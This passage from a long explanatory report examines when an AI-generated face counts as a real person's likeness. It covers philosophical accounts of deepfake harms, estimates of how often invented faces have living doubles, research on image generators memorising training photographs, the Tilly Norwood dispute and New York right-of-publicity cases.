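One reply is that control over something can be important even if the thing need not stay private. People may give their life savings to a stranger, but stealing someone's savings is still much worse than stealing their umbrella. Sexual images could be similar, so that people may publish their own but others seriously wrong them by fabricating such images. Räsänen considers a related reply by Fiona Woollard, that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds, and answers that she doesn't adequately explain why. It is fair to ask for an explanation, and Benn's first premise, that sexual images make a special demand for consent, needs one too. But the explanation need not appeal to romantic love, so Räsänen's dilemma is weaker than it looks.

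His comparison also shows that how wrong an image is doesn't depend only on whom it depicts. One person could make both the apple video and the sexual video from the same photographs, intending both to show Meloni. The two videos would then depict her equally on any of the theories. A rule about images of real people therefore has to take account of what the image shows them doing.

A third group of writers is concerned with power. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) places sexual deepfakes in a longer history of sexual images used against women. Rini and Cohen call them virtual domination, because they turn a real woman into a figure that does whatever its maker wants. Users usually ask for someone in particular, such as a celebrity, former girlfriend or acquaintance. Kirkpatrick accepts that gender oppression explains why many cases are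 so serious, but he thinks it can't fully explain the wrong, because a secret deepfake would also wrong a rich, white, heterosexual man.

### Which relation each wrong depends on

These writers disagree partly because they describe different wrongs. Crippen argues in *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* that how harmful deepfakes are depends significantly on their potential to pass for photographs. Mahr holds that the central harm of sexual deepfakes is that people create and circulate them without consent, not that viewers are deceived. Crippen's claim fits a deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe, and Mahr's fits a sexual video that everyone knows is fake.

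Deception depends on what viewers recognise and believe, not on what the user meant or where the face came from. A caption can make viewers take an image for a real person even without a likeness, as a name did for the face that Grok invented in the Minneapolis case. The user's intention does affect blame, because someone who publishes an accidental lookalike has made a mistake rather than lied. The person depicted may not be the victim. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) lists harms to the public and to related parties separately from harms to the person depicted, and a fake that shows a candidate rescuing a child may help the candidate while misleading viewers.

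Damage to a reputation also depends on recognition, but by particular people, such as the dentist's patients. It doesn't require a fake face. Rini and Cohen recall that in 2016 someone cut a word from a video of Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran itself. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy. The video depicted him on every theory and was false only about what he said.

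People can suffer this kind of damage even when nobody believes the fake. Rini and Cohen retell a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. An aide objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he wants to make the man deny it. A deepfake could also force someone to deny what it shows, and Rini and Cohen count being forced to speak as a harm in itself. This harm requires the public to know whom the fake is about, which a recognisable face or a name can establish.

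Damage to reputation doesn't explain well why sexual fakes are wrong. Benn points out that a fake showing someone as the victim of abuse depicts nothing discreditable about them. Räsänen adds that if the wrong were lost reputation, it would disappear in a society that thought no worse of people for having sex on camera, and he expects most people to reject that conclusion.

Whether these fakes invade privacy is more contentious. Benn argues that a fake made from a public photograph only simulates an intrusion, because it reveals nothing about the person's private life. An article on the Indian fact-checking site BOOM reaches the same conclusion, and warns that treating such fakes as real information about their targets makes them more harmful. In *Pornographic deep fakes*, Keren-Paz (2025) nevertheless proposes that people who distribute realistic intimate fakes of identifiable people should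 be liable for breach of privacy. Benn's argument seems right if privacy means control over facts about oneself, but it is less persuasive if privacy also includes control over who gets to look at one's body, or at something that passes for it.

More than one kind of relation between an image and a person can make the image a sexual use of that person without consent. A recognisable face that the maker meant to show seems to be enough, even if no photograph was involved. A photograph of the person also seems to be enough, even if nobody can recognise them in it. Viewers don't have to be fooled in either case.

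Taking someone's commercial value works differently. A singer's face sells perfume because buyers recognise it, so an advertiser who uses the image in case D profits from her fame even if the user never thought of her. The unknown dentist has little fame to take. A famous name under a stranger's face can also attract buyers, but they are responding to the name rather than the picture. On Kirkpatrick's reading, *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* (Sturino, 2023) treats a person's likeness as private property, which would extend protection to people who aren't famous. However, such a property right would need a rule for deciding which of two identical twins owns the face they share.

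Whether someone can complain that their photographs were used without permission depends only on the causal route. People whose pictures trained a generator can complain even if no generated face resembles them, and the woman in case F can complain even if nobody who sees the copy knows her. The living dentist in case C has no such complaint because the program never used a picture of her, even if the resemblance is exact.

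### The six cases under the three tests

The table shows whether each image looks like the person to viewers who know them, whether the user meant it to show that person and viewers can see them in it, and whether the person's own appearance influenced the face through photographs.

| Case | Looks like the person | The user meant the person | Came from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: named politician, right face | Yes | Yes | Disputed, probably yes: photographs of him shaped the face, but the prompt reaches them only through his name |
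| B: neighbour's name, stranger's face | No | Disputed: the user meant the neighbour, but nobody can see the neighbour in the face | No |
| C: invented dentist, accidental double | Disputed: her patients recognise her, but most viewers have never seen her | No | No |
| D: no name given, famous singer's face | Yes | Disputed, probably no: the user meant some pop star, though a user who recognises her may adopt the image as hers | Disputed, probably yes: many photographs of her shaped the face, but nobody singled her out |
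| E: colleague's photograph, edited | Yes, if the edit keeps the face | Yes | Yes |
| F: near-copy of a training photograph | Yes | No | Yes |

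## How often an invented face matches a living person

If looking like someone is enough to depict them, the clinic's advertisement in case C depicts the living dentist by accident, and a company deciding what to refuse needs to know how common such accidents are. Suchow and Gürkan don't think the dentist was especially unlucky. They base their claim that every well-made synthetic portrait has a double among past, present or future people on a calculation and a small test.

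They call the accident coincidental generation and set four conditions for it:

1. A model created the image. Selecting an existing picture or modifying one doesn't count.
2. The image resembles a real person closely enough to make confusion likely.
3. That person does not appear in the training data.
4. The confusion is an unintended side effect of the system's design or training.

The third condition separates the dentist from the woman in case F. The first condition seems too narrow. It excludes Grok's "unmasked" agent because that image was a modified picture, although the face was as invented as the dentist's and a shop owner suffered for resembling it.

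### The nearest of 7.8 billion neighbours

The calculation takes place in an imaginary face space, where each face is a point and the distance between two points measures how different the faces look to people. If the space has $D$ dimensions, faces can vary in $D$ independent ways. Suchow and Gürkan assume that faces spread evenly through the space, and they set its volume to 1. With $N$ people in it, the average distance from any point to the nearest person is approximately

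$$r_1 \approx \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{1/D}.$$

To see why, divide a cube of volume 1 into $N$ equal cells, one for each person. Each cell has volume $1/N$ and therefore sides of length $(1/N)^{1/D}$, and the nearest person should be about one cell away. For the 7.8 billion people whom Suchow and Gürkan count as living,

$$D = 10:\ r_1 \approx 0.10, \qquad D = 100:\ r_1 \approx 0.80.$$

Two points picked at random in the ten-dimensional cube are about 1.3 apart, so the living person nearest to an invented face is less than a tenth as far from it as a random stranger is. In a hundred dimensions, even the nearest person is a long way off. (The approximation leaves out a factor that is close to 1 in ten dimensions but about 2.5 in a hundred, so the real contrast is greater.)

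The distance from an invented face to its nearest neighbour depends mostly on the number of dimensions, $D$, and adding people reduces it only a little. Halving the distance takes $2^D$ times as many people, which is about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and $10^{30}$ times as many in a hundred. Suchow and Gürkan estimate that 200 billion people will eventually have lived, but counting all of them only reduces the distance from 0.10 to 0.07 when $D = 10$.

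Suchow and Gürkan put $D$ between 7 and 12, which gives distances from 0.04 to 0.15 for living people. The range matches Pincus and Suchow's estimate in *An empirical estimate of the dimensionality of face space*. Pincus and Suchow measured how well people could tell apart random pairs of faces and faces paired with their nearest neighbours, found a ratio of 0.76 between the two, and used the scaling law to infer the number of dimensions. Suchow and Gürkan also argue from everyday experience. Most of us have briefly mistaken a stranger for a friend, which should hardly ever happen in a space with many dimensions, because a person's closest double would be nearly as far away as anyone else.

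Both arguments assume that faces are evenly spread. If real faces cluster, people will have close neighbours even in a space with many dimensions, and the method will underestimate $D$. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) gives some independent support for a low figure. It compressed a face-recognition program's 512 numbers per face to ten, in a way meant to preserve the program's ability to tell people apart. But this result describes a program, and some older research on human perception put the figure at around a hundred.

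### A threshold without a value

A distance of 0.10 means little until we know how close is too close. Suchow and Gürkan write the test as

$$\bar{d}'\, r_1 < c,$$

where $\bar{d}'$ converts distance into how well an average observer can tell faces apart, and $c$ is the distance below which an image resembles somebody too much. They discuss which viewers should determine $c$ but never give it a value.

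The omission matters a great deal. If $c$ is measured in the same units as $r_1$, about $N c^D$ living people are within $c$ of any given face, ignoring a constant factor. In ten dimensions, each invented face has about 800 living doubles at a threshold of 0.2 and about one at 0.1. At 0.05, only one invented face in 1,300 has a double. The uncertainty about $D$ also has a large effect. At a threshold of 0.1, the expected number of doubles is 780 in seven dimensions and 0.008 in twelve. The formula therefore shows only that doubles could be very common.

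Researchers could measure the threshold with a task like the one Guo, Golan and Kriegeskorte (2022) designed, in which people judged both how different two faces looked and whether they showed the same person. Such data would let researchers estimate how likely people are to confuse two faces a given distance apart. Nobody seems to have used such a measurement to complete Suchow and Gürkan's calculation.

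### A thousand portraits and a celebrity detector

Suchow and Gürkan's test does not use the formula. They gave 1,000 synthetic portraits to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-recognition service that can name celebrities. It matched 144 of the portraits to a celebrity, each with a confidence above 50 per cent. The researchers then compared its confidence in each match with its confidence in a real photograph of the same celebrity. Confidence was higher for the real photograph in 85 per cent of the pairs and for the synthetic portrait in the other 15 per cent. So about 21 of the 1,000 portraits (15 per cent of 14 per cent, or 2.1 per cent) looked at least as much like a celebrity to this system as a real photograph did.

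This supports their claim more strongly than it may seem. They say Rekognition recognises about 8 million people, roughly a thousandth of everyone alive. If the portraits matched everyone else at the same rate, each would match about twenty living people on average.

However, the test has no control group. We don't know how often Rekognition would name a celebrity if it were given photographs of 1,000 ordinary people. If it did so 144 times, synthetic faces would be no more likely than real ones to be mistaken for a celebrity, and few people would say that an ordinary person's photograph contains a celebrity's likeness. *FaceKit* (2026) includes such a control. It generated faces of patients with rare diseases and measured how closely 4,746 of them resembled the patients in the training data. They were no closer than 957 photographs of 661 real patients who had been kept out of training.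 That study tested for leaks from training data, not accidental doubles, but the same design would work for both.

The 2.1 per cent is also less reliable than the 144. It depends on a single photograph of each celebrity, and a synthetic face can be a closer match than a photograph that is blurred or twenty years old. Suchow and Gürkan also don't describe removing celebrities whose pictures were in the generator's training data, so some matches may fail their third condition. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a current generator.

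### Lookalikes according to machines and people

The greatest weakness is the use of a face-recognition program's mistakes as a substitute for a human viewer's. The program turns each photograph into a face embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for photographs of the same person. It is built to decide whether two photographs show the same person, not whether two people look alike.

*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) reports similarity scores from ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition program that scores pairs of photographs from −1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two strangers of the same sex and race scored 0.04. Sixty-three pairs of celebrities whom *People* magazine had presented as doubles averaged only 0.15. If strangers' scores follow a bell curve,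 about one pair of strangers in twelve would score at least that high. A program that looked for doubles by score alone would therefore fail to distinguish most of these celebrity pairs from pairs of people who look nothing alike.

Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, tested a commercial system on 400 pairs of unrelated lookalikes collected from the web. They set its false match rate to 0.1 per cent, so that it wrongly matched one in a thousand random pairs of different people. It matched about 30 per cent of the lookalikes, 300 times the rate for random pairs, so its results partly agree with human judgements of likeness. Rathgeb and colleagues warn that faces which look different to people can also get high scores. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, which compared 177 people with ten face-recognition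 networks, found some agreement about pairs of photographs of the same person but "striking disagreement" about which different people resembled each other. Some of Rekognition's 144 matches may therefore be faces that no human would confuse, and it may have missed others that a celebrity's fans would mistake for the celebrity.

Face recognition programs disagree about how often unrelated people look alike. In *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins*, Sami, Soleymani and colleagues (2022) counted the pairs of unrelated people whose similarity score exceeded the average for identical twins. In the same set of photographs, a commercial program found 16,274 such pairs and another program, FaceNet, found 97. In a larger set, FaceNet found 792, or about three in every million pairs.

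Sami and colleagues conclude that lookalikes were rare in their data, but say their samples are too small to estimate how common lookalikes are in the general population. Their finding is compatible with Suchow and Gürkan's, because a resemblance can be rare among pairs and still happen to everyone when each person forms a pair with 7.8 billion others. At a rate of three in a million, everyone would have more than 20,000 strangers as similar to them as an average identical twin. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the score measures something other than what people mean by looking like twins. The same multiplication applies to any program. With a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, an invented face that behaved like a random stranger's would match 7.8 million living people. For the expected number of matches to be less than one, the rate would have to be below about one in eight billion.

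### Faces that cluster and faces that repeat

Real faces aren't spread evenly across the range of possible faces. Relatives look alike, and *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (Joshi, Rigau and colleagues) found that even unrelated doubles are genetically similar. Generated faces are uneven in a different way. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports on an experiment with 125 people at two Australian universities, in which the most advanced synthetic faces tended to be unusually symmetrical, well proportioned and statistically typical. If real faces are also most crowded around the average, an invented dentist with a typical face has more close matches among real people than the formula predicts, while an invented man with a very long jaw and widely spaced eyes has fewer, perhaps none. Uneven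 spread therefore makes Suchow and Gürkan's conclusion more plausible for most generated faces, but less plausible as a claim about all of them.

A generator also has a limited supply of faces. Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, estimated the maximum by treating it as a packing problem. Face embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, where a generator's whole output covers one large patch and the pictures of a single person cover a small one. In the simplest case the sphere is a circle and the patches are arcs, and the capacity is

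$$C = \frac{\theta + \delta}{\phi + \delta},$$

where $\theta$ is half the angle that all the faces span, $\phi$ is half the angle that one person's pictures span, and $\delta$ is a margin that grows as the system tolerates more false matches. With 512 dimensions, they compare areas instead of arcs. For StyleGAN3, a generator that makes only faces, they found room for at most 1.43 million different people at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, about 18,000 at 1 per cent, and 562 at 10 per cent.

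Even the largest of these numbers is tiny compared with the world's population. Either StyleGAN3 cannot produce a double of most living people, or the program would also match thousands of real people to each face it can distinguish. We can't tell which from the estimate, but it is a reason for some scepticism about claims of large numbers of new identities. According to the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a generator called DCFace produced 20,000 synthetic people, but Boddeti and colleagues estimate that it can produce at most 11,900 distinct ones at the strictest of those three rates.

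Newer generators designed for face-recognition research do better. The review *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that the invented people from one of them, Vec2Face, are more distinct from each other than the people in a large collection of real photographs, partly because the real collection contains relatives and labelling mistakes. But ten thousand invented faces could all differ from each other and still each match a living person, so this isn't direct evidence about the dentist.

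General-purpose image generators are much more repetitive. For *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) prompted several of them for group scenes of two to seven people, using 1,200 prompts, and counted the distinct faces as a share of the people requested. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 89.8 per cent, Google's Nano Banana 42.7 per cent and the open model HiDream 16.2 per cent. A woman who resembles one of the faces a generator often repeats may therefore turn up in thousands of strangers' pictures, while most people never appear in any. Borse and colleagues raised the score of another open model, Flux, from 50.5 to 98.3 per cent with further training. Greater variety would spread the accidental matches over more people but wouldn't necessarily make them rarer.

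### Whether anyone would notice

A person can have a double without being mistaken for the double. Rathgeb and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 50 people tried to distinguish lookalikes from photographs of the same person. They did little better than guessing, but they improved when they knew the faces. This partly protects the living dentist, because the patients who would think of her when they saw the advertisement are better at telling her apart from the woman in it. Strangers would easily confuse the two, but they have no reason to think of the dentist.

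Knowing what someone looks like is less useful for spotting a generated image when the likeness is accurate. Researchers at Swansea University (2025) showed people real and generated pictures of Hollywood stars, including Paul Rudd and Olivia Wilde, and found that knowing a face didn't help much in spotting the fakes. A patient who accepts that a generated face is the dentist's probably won't notice that it is synthetic.

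For a double to be noticed, someone who knows her also has to see the picture. If an average person knows about 5,000 faces and an invented face has exactly one living double, the chance that a randomly chosen viewer knows the double is 5,000 in 7.8 billion, or about one in 1.6 million. A stock image seen by ten million random people would reach about six who know her. With twenty doubles, it would reach more than a hundred who know one of them. Most generated pictures have far fewer viewers, so even if nearly every invented face had a double, nearly all the doubles would go unnoticed. A double is much more likely to be noticed if she is a celebrity, whom millions of viewers know, or a dentist whose lookalike appears on a billboard in her own town.

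Search engines remove much of this protection, because they can compare an invented face with huge numbers of photographs at once. Cooper and Farid say this happened in Minneapolis, where a reverse image search on Grok's picture led people to the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the second of the two men strangers blamed for the shooting. The source of his name was unclear at first, but if they are right, he was blamed partly by chance, because another attempt at unmasking the agent might have led the same search to somebody else. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT fill in the lower face of one masked US senator 100 times, the results varied in their similarity to the senator's real portrait, from 0.29 to 0.54.

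## What training photographs leave in a generated face

A reverse image search can find a person who resembles an invented face, but it can't show whether the generator learned the face from that person's photographs. The singer in case D and the dentist in case C both closely resemble the pictures in question, but on the causal view they differ in whether their photographs taught the generator the face. That difference has little practical use unless somebody can detect it.

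### Near-exact copies

The clearest trace is a copy of a whole photograph. The best-known example is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. Carlini and colleagues typed her name into Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, and got back her Wikipedia profile picture almost unchanged. They measured the difference between two pictures $a$ and $b$, each made up of $d$ colour values between 0 and 1, as

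$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

The generated portrait differed from the original by 0.031. Saving a picture as a fairly compressed JPEG file changes it by 0.02 on average.

To look for more copies, the researchers took the captions of the 350,000 pictures that recurred most often in the training data and generated 500 images from each. Images that are not copies should differ from one another, because each starts from different noise. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a copy and checked the training data. They found 94 copies within a distance cutoff of 0.15, and 109 when they included near-copies judged by eye. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 per cent of the copies.

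That is about one caption in 3,200, and the researchers chose these captions because they were the most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied pictures had appeared at least a hundred times in the training data. But when the researchers tried 500 unusual pictures on Google's Imagen, a larger model, it reproduced three that had each appeared only once. The same approach found none in Stable Diffusion after 10,000 attempts.

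Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, a legal essay on copyright, treat memorisation as a property of the model rather than of its output. A model has memorised a photograph if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the photograph. In their terms, extraction is when a user deliberately obtains such a copy, and regurgitation is when the model outputs one, whatever the user intended. The Lotz portrait was an extraction, since the researchers asked for her by name and were looking for copies. Case F is regurgitation without extraction. Because memorisation happens during training, a model may contain copies even if a search of its output finds none.

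A copy is strong evidence of where a face came from, but most faces with a real source aren't copies. Carlini and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. The result was entirely recognisable, but they did not count it as memorised because it differed from every training picture by more than 0.3. Photographs of Obama must have shaped that face, though comparing pixels would not show this.

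### How many photographs a model needs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, tried to find out how many pictures of a person a model must be trained on before it can produce a recognisable new one. They call this number the imitation threshold. The ideal experiment would train separate models on the same data with different numbers of one person's pictures added, starting from none. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a person with 100,000 available pictures, so they compared many people within a single trained model instead.

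They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, ranging from obscure to very famous. To count each person's training pictures, they searched the captions for the name and used a face-recognition program to check that the person was really there. They then generated 1,000 close-up portraits of each person. If $g_1, \dots, g_m$ are the face embeddings of the generated portraits and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ those of the training pictures, the person's imitation score is the average similarity over all pairs:

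$$S = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(g_i, t_j).$$

Finally, they lined people up by number of pictures and used a statistical procedure to find where the scores first jumped.

In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, likeness scores jumped at 234 training pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. In version 2.1, which used a larger training collection and a different text encoder, they jumped at 369 and 527. Scores were close to 0 for people with few pictures and reached about 0.5 for the most famous. Fifteen volunteers rated 100 generated images of 40 celebrities, and their ratings largely agreed with the program's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The threshold correctly predicted whether the volunteers saw a likeness 82.5 per cent of the time.

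The likeness improves with the number of photographs, which is good evidence that photographs of a famous person shape the face that the person's name produces, as the "probably yes" for case A assumed. But the threshold describes a group and is a poor guide to any one member. The method assumes that the model learns equally from every picture of a person, which Verma and colleagues admit is not quite true. One celebrity, Cacee Cobb, had 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but the model imitated her badly. She was alone in only six of them, so the model may not have learned which face her name belonged to. Verma and colleagues suspect that politicians have a lower threshold because they more often appear alone.

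Different spellings of a name can make the count too low. The actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, but the model imitated her much better than other people with similar counts. She had another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". Verma and colleagues conclude that the models can't imitate anyone with fewer than 200 pictures. That fits case B, since few neighbours have 200 captioned photographs online, but it doesn't guarantee privacy, because the count leaves out pictures whose captions don't mention the person and the study tested only requests by name.

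### People nobody asked for

A generated image can also show a real person's face when the prompt doesn't name them. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2026, first released in 2025), Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 ordinary descriptions of goods for sale, such as clothes, rugs and phone cases. Some of the results contained real people, whom the researchers traced to photographs on shopping sites, and they could name one of these people.

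They attribute this to the way print-to-order shops reuse photographs. Software lays one design after another over the same picture of a model in a T-shirt, and many websites display the results. The training data therefore contain many pictures that are identical except for the design. A network trained on them can learn the model's face and pose as part of what a T-shirt looks like, just as it learns the collar.

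Of the 108 product descriptions, 43 produced at least one of these stock pictures, and Yarkoni and colleagues identified 67 different ones. Many of the 67 showed only household goods, so this isn't a count of exposed faces. They also tried 35 short requests that people had typed into image generators, choosing ones that mentioned the same products. Fifteen of these requests produced copied elements. That suggests ordinary users do sometimes get such pictures, but a sample this small and selective can't show how often.

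The shop models are in the same position as the woman in case F. A user who received such a picture would reasonably assume the person in it was invented, and would have no reason to ask permission to publish it. The shop model was once paid to pose for this kind of picture and now appears in one without being paid.

Some results were blends. In one, the researchers matched a tattoo to one real photograph and the hair to another. They speculate that other images mix much smaller fragments from many more photographs, in which case it may be impossible to work out the sources.

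Real faces can leak into collections of invented ones too. Face-recognition researchers generate these collections partly to avoid using people's photographs without consent, but the generators learned from real faces. *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021) compared a face generator's output with its training photographs, using five face-matching methods. Identities appeared to have carried over according to some methods but not others. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) studied six newer collections and found leaked samples in all of them.

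An invented face could also closely match a training photograph by coincidence, so a test for leaks needs a control like FaceKit's. Using that control, FaceKit found no sign of a leak among its invented patients.

### One person's share in one face

Data attribution is the attempt to measure how much particular training pictures contributed to a model's output. It resembles the test of asking how an image would change if someone had a different nose, except that it removes the person altogether. Suppose researchers train a generator on a collection $D$, and train another on the same collection without any photograph of person $p$. They give both the same prompt and the same starting noise, and compare the faces. Training involves chance, so even two generators trained on identical data will produce somewhat different faces. The person's contribution is whatever difference remains after allowing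 for this:

$$C_p = \overline{d(x_D,\, x_{D \setminus p})} - \overline{d(x_D,\, x'_D)}.$$

Here $x_D$ and $x'_D$ are faces from two generators trained on the full collection, and $x_{D \setminus p}$ is a face from a generator trained without $p$. The distance between two faces is $d$, and the bars indicate averages over many training runs.

A large value of $C_p$ would be about the best evidence that a face came from $p$, but $C_p$ is expensive to measure. Carlini and colleagues considered a method that trains hundreds of models on different parts of the data to find the most influential pictures, but training even one large model costs millions of dollars. Cheaper methods use the finished model to estimate how its output would change if a given picture had not been in the data. These estimates can be rough for large networks, and researchers can check them properly only on models small enough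 to retrain.

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the pictures most similar to the output. This works well when the output is a copy of a training picture. Otherwise, the search finds the training face that looks most like the generated one, even though that person's photographs may have influenced the output no more than anyone else's. The resemblance can then be mistaken for evidence of where the generated face came from.

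Removing photographs one at a time can also mislead. If the data contain two copies of the same portrait, deleting one may change nothing, even though deleting both may make the face disappear. Each copy would get an influence score of zero although the portrait is the only source of the face. A fair test has to remove every photograph of the person, and these are hard to find when many captions don't give a name.

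Estimating whether a picture was in the training data at all is easier. On small models they had trained themselves, Carlini and colleagues correctly identified more than 70 per cent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other pictures. But a photograph can be in the data without visibly affecting a particular face. Kaplan's word "significant" also has no defined threshold, and no attribution method can supply one.

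These findings may not hold for the generators of 2026. Verma and colleagues tested models from 2022 whose training collections were public. The newest models that Yarkoni and colleagues tested were Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, all from 2024. These still reproduced some of the shop pictures, though less often and less exactly, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes reproduced only a person's pose. Developers can reduce copying by removing repeated pictures from the training data. However, Imagen's results suggest that larger models memorise more, so newer generators won't necessarily copy less. The companies that run the leading closed generators don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how many photographs of someone it contains. If a generator also searches the web, even its full training data wouldn't show everywhere a face came from.

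### The dispute over Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is a computer-generated actress created by the London studio Particle6. The studio's founder, Eline van der Velden, presented the character to the film industry in Zurich in September 2025, and the Scottish actress Briony Monroe soon said it had her face. In an Instagram post quoted in Hollywood Life's *Who — or What — Is Tilly Norwood?*, Monroe wrote that an image of her face "may have been used" for one picture. In STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*, she pointed to a picture with a medieval theme and said the character looks different in every clip. Particle6 told STV News that the resemblance was a coincidence and that it had not used her likeness, image, voice or personal data "in any way".

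Stella Hennen, a musician in Nashville, also recognised herself in the character and called it her doppelgänger in a video that had almost 700,000 views, according to IBTimes UK's *This TikTok Musician Could Be AI Actress Tilly Norwood's Real-Life Double*. The studio denied using her likeness too. Fortune (2025) quoted the actor Mara Wilson, who thought the character was a composite of "hundreds of living young women". The face can't have come mainly from both Monroe and Hennen, and if it came from hundreds of women, neither of them contributed much. If accidental resemblances are common, we would also expect one face to have two doubles.

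Van der Velden says she wanted an original character, not a deepfake. She told Priestley, in *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, that she used publicly available tools and needed almost 2,000 attempts to get the face right. But in July 2026 she said that she had limited visibility into the tools' training data and that "we just have to accept that it's been trained on all of us", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026). "In any way" is therefore too strong if it includes training. Particle6 can know which photographs its staff uploaded, but not whether another company trained a generator on Monroe's.

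Monroe would have to prove different things depending on how she thinks her face got into the picture. If she thinks someone uploaded her photograph, the evidence would be in the studio's records of uploads, prompts and discarded versions. Equity, the British performers' union, is supporting her and has found one way to ask for such records. Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent* describes the union's plan for tens of thousands of actors to make subject access requests, which oblige an organisation to disclose the personal data it holds about someone.

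If Monroe thinks instead that the generator had already learned her face, the studio's records won't settle the matter. An expert would need the exact version of the tool and access to its training data to count the pictures of her. The expert could also prompt the tool with Monroe's name. If it couldn't produce her face, that would count against a learned likeness but wouldn't rule one out, because the shop models appeared without their names. Much better evidence of a learned likeness would be a photograph of Monroe that matched the medieval picture in pose, lighting and stray details as well as in the face, because that would be unlikely to happen by chance.

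Monroe would also have to address the possibility of coincidence. The character's face varies, huge numbers of people have seen it, and Monroe chose the picture that looked most like her. A fairer test would use pictures she hadn't chosen, and have people who knew nothing of the dispute judge whether she looked more like the character than other women of her age and colouring did. Even a clear result would show only that she looks like the character. Her claim about mannerisms, which Digital Watch also mentions, would need evidence from video. Van der Velden now acts some of the character's scenes herself, with the character laid over her performance, but she told Priestley the change was recent, so it can't explain the clips from 2025.

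Neither side appears to have published evidence of this kind. In 2026 Particle6 gave the character a website that describes it as an awareness project and calls for rules on consent and likeness. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that on 30 November the two and other actors signed an open letter, organised by Equity, asking the British government for rights over a person's appearance, voice and mannerisms. If such a right protected an actor's appearance regardless of how a generator produced it, someone in Monroe's position would no longer need to search the training data.

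## How courts decide whose likeness a picture is

Courts were deciding whose likeness a picture was long before image generators existed, and in most of the leading cases nobody had to search for a source photograph, as Briony Monroe might have to. In the United States, the question arises under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It is mostly state law, so its reach varies from state to state. Germany instead gives people a right to their own image, which isn't limited to commercial uses. As Zeitzmann (2022) summarises the German rule in *Le BGH statue sur les limites de la publicité pour un tribute-show*, nobody may distribute or publicly display a person's portrait without consent, except in cases such as portraits from contemporary history or ones that serve a higher artistic interest.

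Fahey (2018) recounts in *Lohan v Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc* that in 1902 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed a girl's claim against a company that had used about 25,000 copies of her photograph to advertise its flour, because the state recognised no right of privacy. The legislature responded the next year with New York's version of the right, now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law. These sections forbid anyone to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue. Courts have kept the right narrow, and news, satire and fiction mostly fall outside it, but courts must still decide when a picture counts as a picture of the plaintiff.

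### People seen from behind, and a character in a game

In July 1977 Susan Cohen and her four-year-old daughter Samantha were bathing naked in a stream on a friend's land in Woodstock. A man photographed them from behind and sold the pictures to Herbal Concepts, which put one in magazine advertisements for a cellulite treatment called Au Naturel. Neither face was visible, but Susan's husband, Ira, recognised them both when he came across the advertisement.

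The five judges who heard the first appeal in *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc* disagreed about what the Cohens had to show. Two wanted a likeness that other people could recognise, while two thought it enough that the picture was of the Cohens and that they could recognise themselves. Silverman reasoned that this statute protects a person's own feelings, whereas defamation law protects their reputation among others. An opposing opinion objected that nothing in the photograph distinguished the Cohens from "millions of other people".

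The Court of Appeals sided with the first pair. Simons (1984) wrote that a plaintiff must be "capable of being identified from the advertisement alone", and that a judge should consider how clear the picture is, which features it shows and how distinctive they are. Here the hair, build and posture were visible, and seeing a mother and child together could make each easier to recognise. A jury could therefore find that someone familiar with the Cohens would recognise them. In a footnote, Simons left open whether it is enough for plaintiffs to recognise themselves.

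This partly settles whose recognition counts in New York. The relevant viewer is someone who knows the person, so the patients of the dentist in case C would qualify. The case also shows that recognition can be hard to test fairly. Ira Cohen had been at the stream and chased the photographer away, so the defendants argued that he knew who was in the picture without having to recognise anyone. Simons replied that a jury could still believe he had recognised the people in it from the picture itself.

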